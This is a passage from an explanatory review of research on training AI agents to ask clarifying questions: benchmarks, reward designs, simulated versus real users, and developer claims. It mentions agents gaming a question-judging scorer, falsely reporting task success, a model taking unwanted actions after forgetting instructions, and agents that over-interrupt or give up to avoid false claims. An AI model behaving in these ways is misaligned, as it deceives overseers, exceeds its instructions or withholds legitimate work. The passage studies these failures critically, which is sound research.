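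By early December, the best model on Scale Labs' ranking, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored about 80, so the weakness is clearly not permanent. The reason for the improvement is less clear. Developers may have trained for this skill or on the two thirds of the tasks that are public, or the models may simply have become more capable. The test conditions have probably changed too, because some older models now score higher than they did in the paper. Opus 4.6, for example, has risen from 24 to 38.

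### What training on HiL-Bench taught

Scale Labs trained two versions of Qwen3 32B, an open model, one on 120 database tasks and the other on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. During training, the agent earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the run, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

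Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. The version trained on databases also asked better questions in software tasks, and the version trained on software asked better questions in database tasks, though these gains were smaller. The reward did not depend on solving the task, so the higher success rate supports the idea that better questions lead to better work. But with 30 test tasks, one task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.

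The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the same question-matching model judged questions in both kinds of task, so the agent may partly have learned to phrase questions that this judge accepts. Every training request was also incomplete, so the agent couldn't learn when to ask nothing.

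The reward also penalizes useless questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 15%, and an agent that asks five useless questions for every useful one still makes a net gain. A busy user would set a larger penalty. The reward ignores timing as well, although an answer about the goal is often most useful before the work begins.

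A better training set would pair each incomplete task with a complete version, as Liu and colleagues do in their benchmark, and the scorer would reward the agent only when it handles both correctly. The scorer should also check what the agent has already done. Liu and colleagues point out that a correction in words can't undo an irreversible action, so an agent that raises the right objection only after sending an email shouldn't earn the reward.

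### Comparing runs with and without an answer

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 15,000 questions about financial tables, 16% of them ambiguous and the rest complete. In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table listed one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got the same request back and gave a wrong answer. The trained model asked which period the user meant.

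To reward the second kind of question, the researchers use a fixed copy of the model to calculate the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio is 4 and the reward is about 0.42. If the reply only repeats the request, the reward is close to zero.

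A second reward covers the decision to ask for clarification. The agent gains 0.3 if it asks when a question is ambiguous and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks when the question is clear, and gets nothing extra for answering a clear question directly.

| Training | Answer quality (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
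| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward for the decision to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

The model rarely asked questions without the second reward. When only the first was removed, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were worse. The model also did about as well as before on general-knowledge questions, where it asked in less than 10% of cases.

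The trained model still interrupts too often. Only about one question in six is ambiguous, so if the test data have the same mix, roughly 60% of its interruptions were about clear requests. The penalty of 0.3 is evidently too weak for a user who dislikes interruptions, and raising it risks making the model silent again. The method also needs the correct answer and a label for each ambiguous request, which are easy to get for a table but not for a week of office work.

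*SpeakRL* (2025) has a second model score the quality of each question, so training doesn't require a known answer. It reports higher task success with shorter conversations, but the agent can learn to ask questions that the second model scores highly even if they aren't useful.

### Do the lessons carry over to people?

All these agents learned from programs that play the user or return prepared answers. A simulated user has a precisely defined goal, replies at once and never gets annoyed, so an agent might learn habits that fail with real people.

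*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) hid up to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions, then trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details in the assistant's final description. Training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. It made almost no difference when the assistant couldn't ask anything, so the model had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

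Then 76 people each described six photographs to an assistant, which asked questions before producing an image. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.81 questions per image on average, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Both assistants' questions brought the image closer to the photograph, but the improvement was about twice as large with the trained assistant. People also read and wrote more with it, about 267 words per image instead of 195, because both questions and answers were longer.

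This is the best evidence that what agents learn from simulated users can transfer to real ones. The gain persisted with human participants and a different scorer, since the comparison with the photograph didn't use the judge from training. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, while many real users work out what they want as they go.

The study has much less evidence about stopping. With real people, the assistant always had another question ready, and the person decided when to end. In simulations where the assistant made that decision, the trained versions usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail. This is unsurprising because the training had fixed the number of questions and never rewarded a good decision to stop. Training with simulated users who lost patience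 didn't help, even when the test users were also impatient.

Real users may also answer badly. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated this by replacing sentences in a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]" at a fixed rate. At a rate of 40%, Qwen3.5-4B trained with ideal users solved 41.2% of customer service tasks, down from 53.9%, and 74.6% of booking tasks, down from 85.5%. It still did better than the untrained model, which solved 32.0% and 69.0% under the same conditions.

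Training with incomplete replies brought no reliable improvement, and a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after an incomplete reply without clearly raising its success. Results improved when the agent wrote down, before each step, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. The training could then group attempts that had reached the same situation and give a step extra credit if its attempt ended better than the group's average. With 40% of sentences missing, success on the booking tasks rose from 74.8% to 81.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 72.0% to 76.8% for a smaller one. Three runs of a single setup had differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the smaller model's 4.8-point gain could be chance.

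Researchers can also make the simulated users more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a progression from cooperative users to vague and emotional ones, then to users with lasting personalities. In *MIMESIS*, Wu et al. (2026) train the simulator itself on conversations between people and assistants, including people's own accounts of why they sent a message and how they reacted to the reply. This addresses the objection directly, but a simulator built from past conversations can't show how people will respond to an agent that asks in a new way.

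An agent could also learn the quirks of the simulated user it trains with. In an early trial by Bao and colleagues, agents trained with one of two simulated users at first scored higher with that user than with the other, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but the order reversed after further training. Varying the simulated user and the scorer during training, and testing with ones the agent hasn't encountered, would reduce this risk.

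### What developers say they train

Anthropic says it includes ambiguous situations in Claude's training and reinforces pausing instead of assuming. The document that sets out Claude's intended character also favours raising concerns, asking for clarification or declining, rather than acting on assumptions. The company wants Claude to distinguish gaps it can fill by research from questions of preference that only the user can answer.

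Anthropic cites Claude Code's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that this training works. The evidence is weak because it includes no comparison with a model that lacked the training, and product features may also affect how often Claude Code asks. Rewarding pauses can also make a model pause too often. Anthropic's advice to discourage "Shall I apply this?" in unattended runs suggests that some models still pause when they shouldn't, though it doesn't show why.

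OpenAI trained a different skill, remembering instructions, after its long-running model took unwanted actions. It found that its models got worse at this during long runs, and that the training kept the model within its instructions for longer. An agent that has forgotten "check with me before you publish" won't stop to ask before publishing, however well it judges uncertainty. OpenAI also turned the incidents into tests and reports that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in use. It gives no figures, and at the same time it added a monitor that can pause a session, so the improvement can't all be credited to the training.

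### What would settle it

The decisive experiment would compare two versions of one capable model, one trained only to complete tasks and the other also penalized during training for false claims and for each question it asks. Each version would run with and without the long instructions and the separate completion check. The tasks should be long and of a kind absent from both versions' training. Some requests should be complete, some should leave out needed details, and some should be impossible. Real people should give the instructions and answer the questions.

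Researchers would score finished work and truthful reports separately, as Chen and colleagues did in their simulated houses. They would also count needless questions, questions the agent should have asked but didn't, and tasks it handed back but could have done. A single combined score would hide the fact that an agent avoids false claims by giving up. Researchers would need about 430 failed runs of each version to distinguish one that falsely reports success in 10% of its failed runs from one that does so in 5%.

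If the specially trained version did as well without instructions and checks as the other version did with them, developers could start removing them for that kind of work. If the check still caught many false claims by the trained version, developers would have to keep it. The researchers should also repeat the test after further training on new tasks, because a later round that rewards only completion could teach the model to go back to guessing.
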